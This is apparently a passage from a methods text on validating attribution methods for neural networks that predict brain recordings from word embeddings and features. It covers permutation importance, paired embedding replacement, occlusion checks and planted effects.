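Many encoding models receive word embeddings instead of a few named features. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds, that a language model uses to represent a word. The numbers have no labels, and together they can contain information that the analyst believes is in a separate feature.

Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, found word length in the embeddings of the language model ELMo. They used MEG recordings of three people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book, one word every half second. They used linear models to predict the recordings from the embedding, the number of letters, or both. They then used the predictions to work out which of two sets of 20 words a person had been reading.

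The accuracy shared by the embedding and word length was calculated by adding their separate accuracies and subtracting the accuracy of the combined model. If the embedding alone gave 60%, length alone 56% and both together 61%, the shared accuracy would be 55%, or five points above chance. From about 100 ms, the two inputs shared accuracy at the back of the head, where an early length effect should be. Three readers are too few to establish much about the brain, but it is plausible that the embedding contains information about word length, and this can be checked by predicting letter counts from embeddings.

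Toneva and Wehbe did not shuffle any inputs, but their finding applies to permutation importance. If a network receives both an embedding and a length feature, shuffling the length feature leaves the length information in the embedding intact.

Suppose the signal is 0.06 × length plus noise, with variance 1, and the embedding reproduces length exactly. A network can take length from either input or from both:

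| Weight on the length feature | Weight on length in the embedding | ΔR, length feature shuffled | ΔR, embedding shuffled | ΔR, both shuffled as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.060 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

All four networks make identical predictions for real words, and all the scores are faithful, but an analyst who shuffled only the length feature could conclude anything from "length explains the whole prediction" to "length doesn't matter". Shuffling both inputs as a pair gives the same result for all four, but it also destroys the other information in the embedding, such as meaning and part of speech.

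Shuffling the embedding's numbers one at a time doesn't solve this. If the network spreads the same effect evenly over 100 independent numbers, each gets a weight of 0.006 and a ΔR of 0.0006. The chance variation in an average over 99 readers would be about 0.0005, so most of the scores would look like noise even though the numbers matter a great deal together.

A better approach would adapt the paired replacement that Semenkov and colleagues used on brain signals. The analyst would replace each word's embedding first with that of another word of the same length, then with that of a word of a different length. Each new word should have the same part of speech as the original and a similar frequency. Both replacements destroy the word's meaning, but only the second changes its length, so the difference in accuracy between them estimates how much the network relies on length information in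 the embedding. The length feature should change with the embedding so that the two stay consistent.

To test an embedding as a whole, the analyst can remove all of it. d'Ascoli and colleagues did this with TRIBE v2, which receives separate embeddings for text, sound and video. They retrained it with only some of the three and compared the accuracy. Text alone gave the least accurate predictions overall, but it did best in language areas and much of the prefrontal lobe.

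During training, they also blanked out each kind of input with a probability of 30%, always keeping at least one. A network trained like this has already seen examples with missing inputs, so removing one later involves less extrapolation. The same technique could work for word features in the DRE.

### Scores for a single word

A pass provides very little evidence about methods that explain a single prediction. For example, suppose a planted feature *z* has a weight of 0.04 for nouns and no effect on other words, and half the words are nouns. In a network that has learned this, shuffling *z* raises the squared error by 0.0016. A different network could give *z* a weight of 0.04 for every word. Its error would also rise by 0.0016, because shuffling *z* makes its predictions no worse for the words that *z* does not affect.

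Permutation importance correctly gives *z* the same score in both networks. For a verb, though, a correct local attribution would be zero in the first network and usually nonzero in the second. The analyst can't tell from the global score which of the two networks they have, so they can't use that score to check whether a local method's attributions are correct.

### Other networks

A pass in the DRE also gives limited information about other networks. *EEG-Xplain* provides some of the clearest evidence. Its check keeps the network's weights fixed, masks one EEG channel at a time, and correlates the resulting drops in output with each method's scores.

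On normal EEG recordings, occlusion had a correlation of 0.991 with the check in a network called EEGMamba and −0.412 in one called BIOT. The negative value was not statistically significant, but a strong positive one should have been almost guaranteed, because occlusion nearly repeats the check. Both mask part of the input and measure how much the network's confidence falls. The mismatch is probably because BIOT's output depends heavily on what replaces the missing signal. On abnormal recordings, occlusion's correlation with the check in BIOT was 0.762.

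A method can also locate important channels well but important moments badly. In a third network, CBraMod, occlusion had a correlation of 0.991 for channels in abnormal recordings, but −0.700 for time segments in a different dataset. The negative correlation could be chance, since there were only five segments, but these results give no reason to assume that a method that works for channels also works for time segments. A new network for the reading test would therefore need separate checks of both.

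Agreement between methods is not a good substitute for such checks. For abnormal recordings in BIOT, four of the methods ranked the channels fairly similarly, but their correlations with the masking check were only −0.02 to 0.27. Occlusion agreed less with the other methods but correlated with the check far more strongly than they did, although its similarity to the check gave it an advantage.

Results from randomisation tests don't always carry over to other kinds of input either. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same maps for trained and randomised image classifiers. When Thomas and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their fMRI networks, Guided Backpropagation's maps were among those that changed most. A researcher relying on the image result would have rejected the method on fMRI data for the wrong reason, while relying on the fMRI result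 might have led them to trust it too much on images.

### What to test directly

Planted effects help in most of these cases because the analyst knows the right answer whatever the network or task. The analyst should choose what to plant, and what else to check, based on the new input.

| New input | Direct test | Result that supports the scores |
|---|---|---|
| New words, same task | Check accuracy on the new words, and score very long words separately | Accuracy stays above chance, and squared-error scores change in line with the spread of the feature |
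| Feature without a known answer | Add a random feature with the same correlations to length and frequency, then plant an effect of it in a copy of the recordings | The random feature scores zero before planting and the right amount afterwards |
| Another task | Write a new specification from experiments on that task, such as the response to loudness in listening | The scores match effects that reading experiments would not predict |
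| Word embedding | Replace embeddings with those of words that match or differ in one property, after planting an effect of that property | Only replacements that change the property lower accuracy by the planted amount |
| Score for a single word | Plant an effect in nouns only | The method gives the planted feature importance for nouns and none for other words |
| Another network | Retrain it with planted effects at several places and times | The scores recover both the places and the times |

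Planted effects test whether the method correctly identifies what the network has learned. They can't show that the brain responds to concreteness, because the analyst added the effect. Researchers need a new experiment to show that, using concrete and abstract words that match in length, frequency and time on the screen.

Such an experiment is feasible even for a weak effect. Suppose the network has a weight of 0.02 for concreteness, and the two groups of words differ in concreteness by two standard deviations. Their average responses should differ by 0.04 on a signal with variance 1. With 250 words of each kind and 40 new readers, the standard error would be about 0.014 if the effect is similar in everyone, so the difference would be nearly three standard errors from zero. Because the network analysis has already identified one sensor and time point, the researchers can test the prediction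 there without correcting for 70,980 others.
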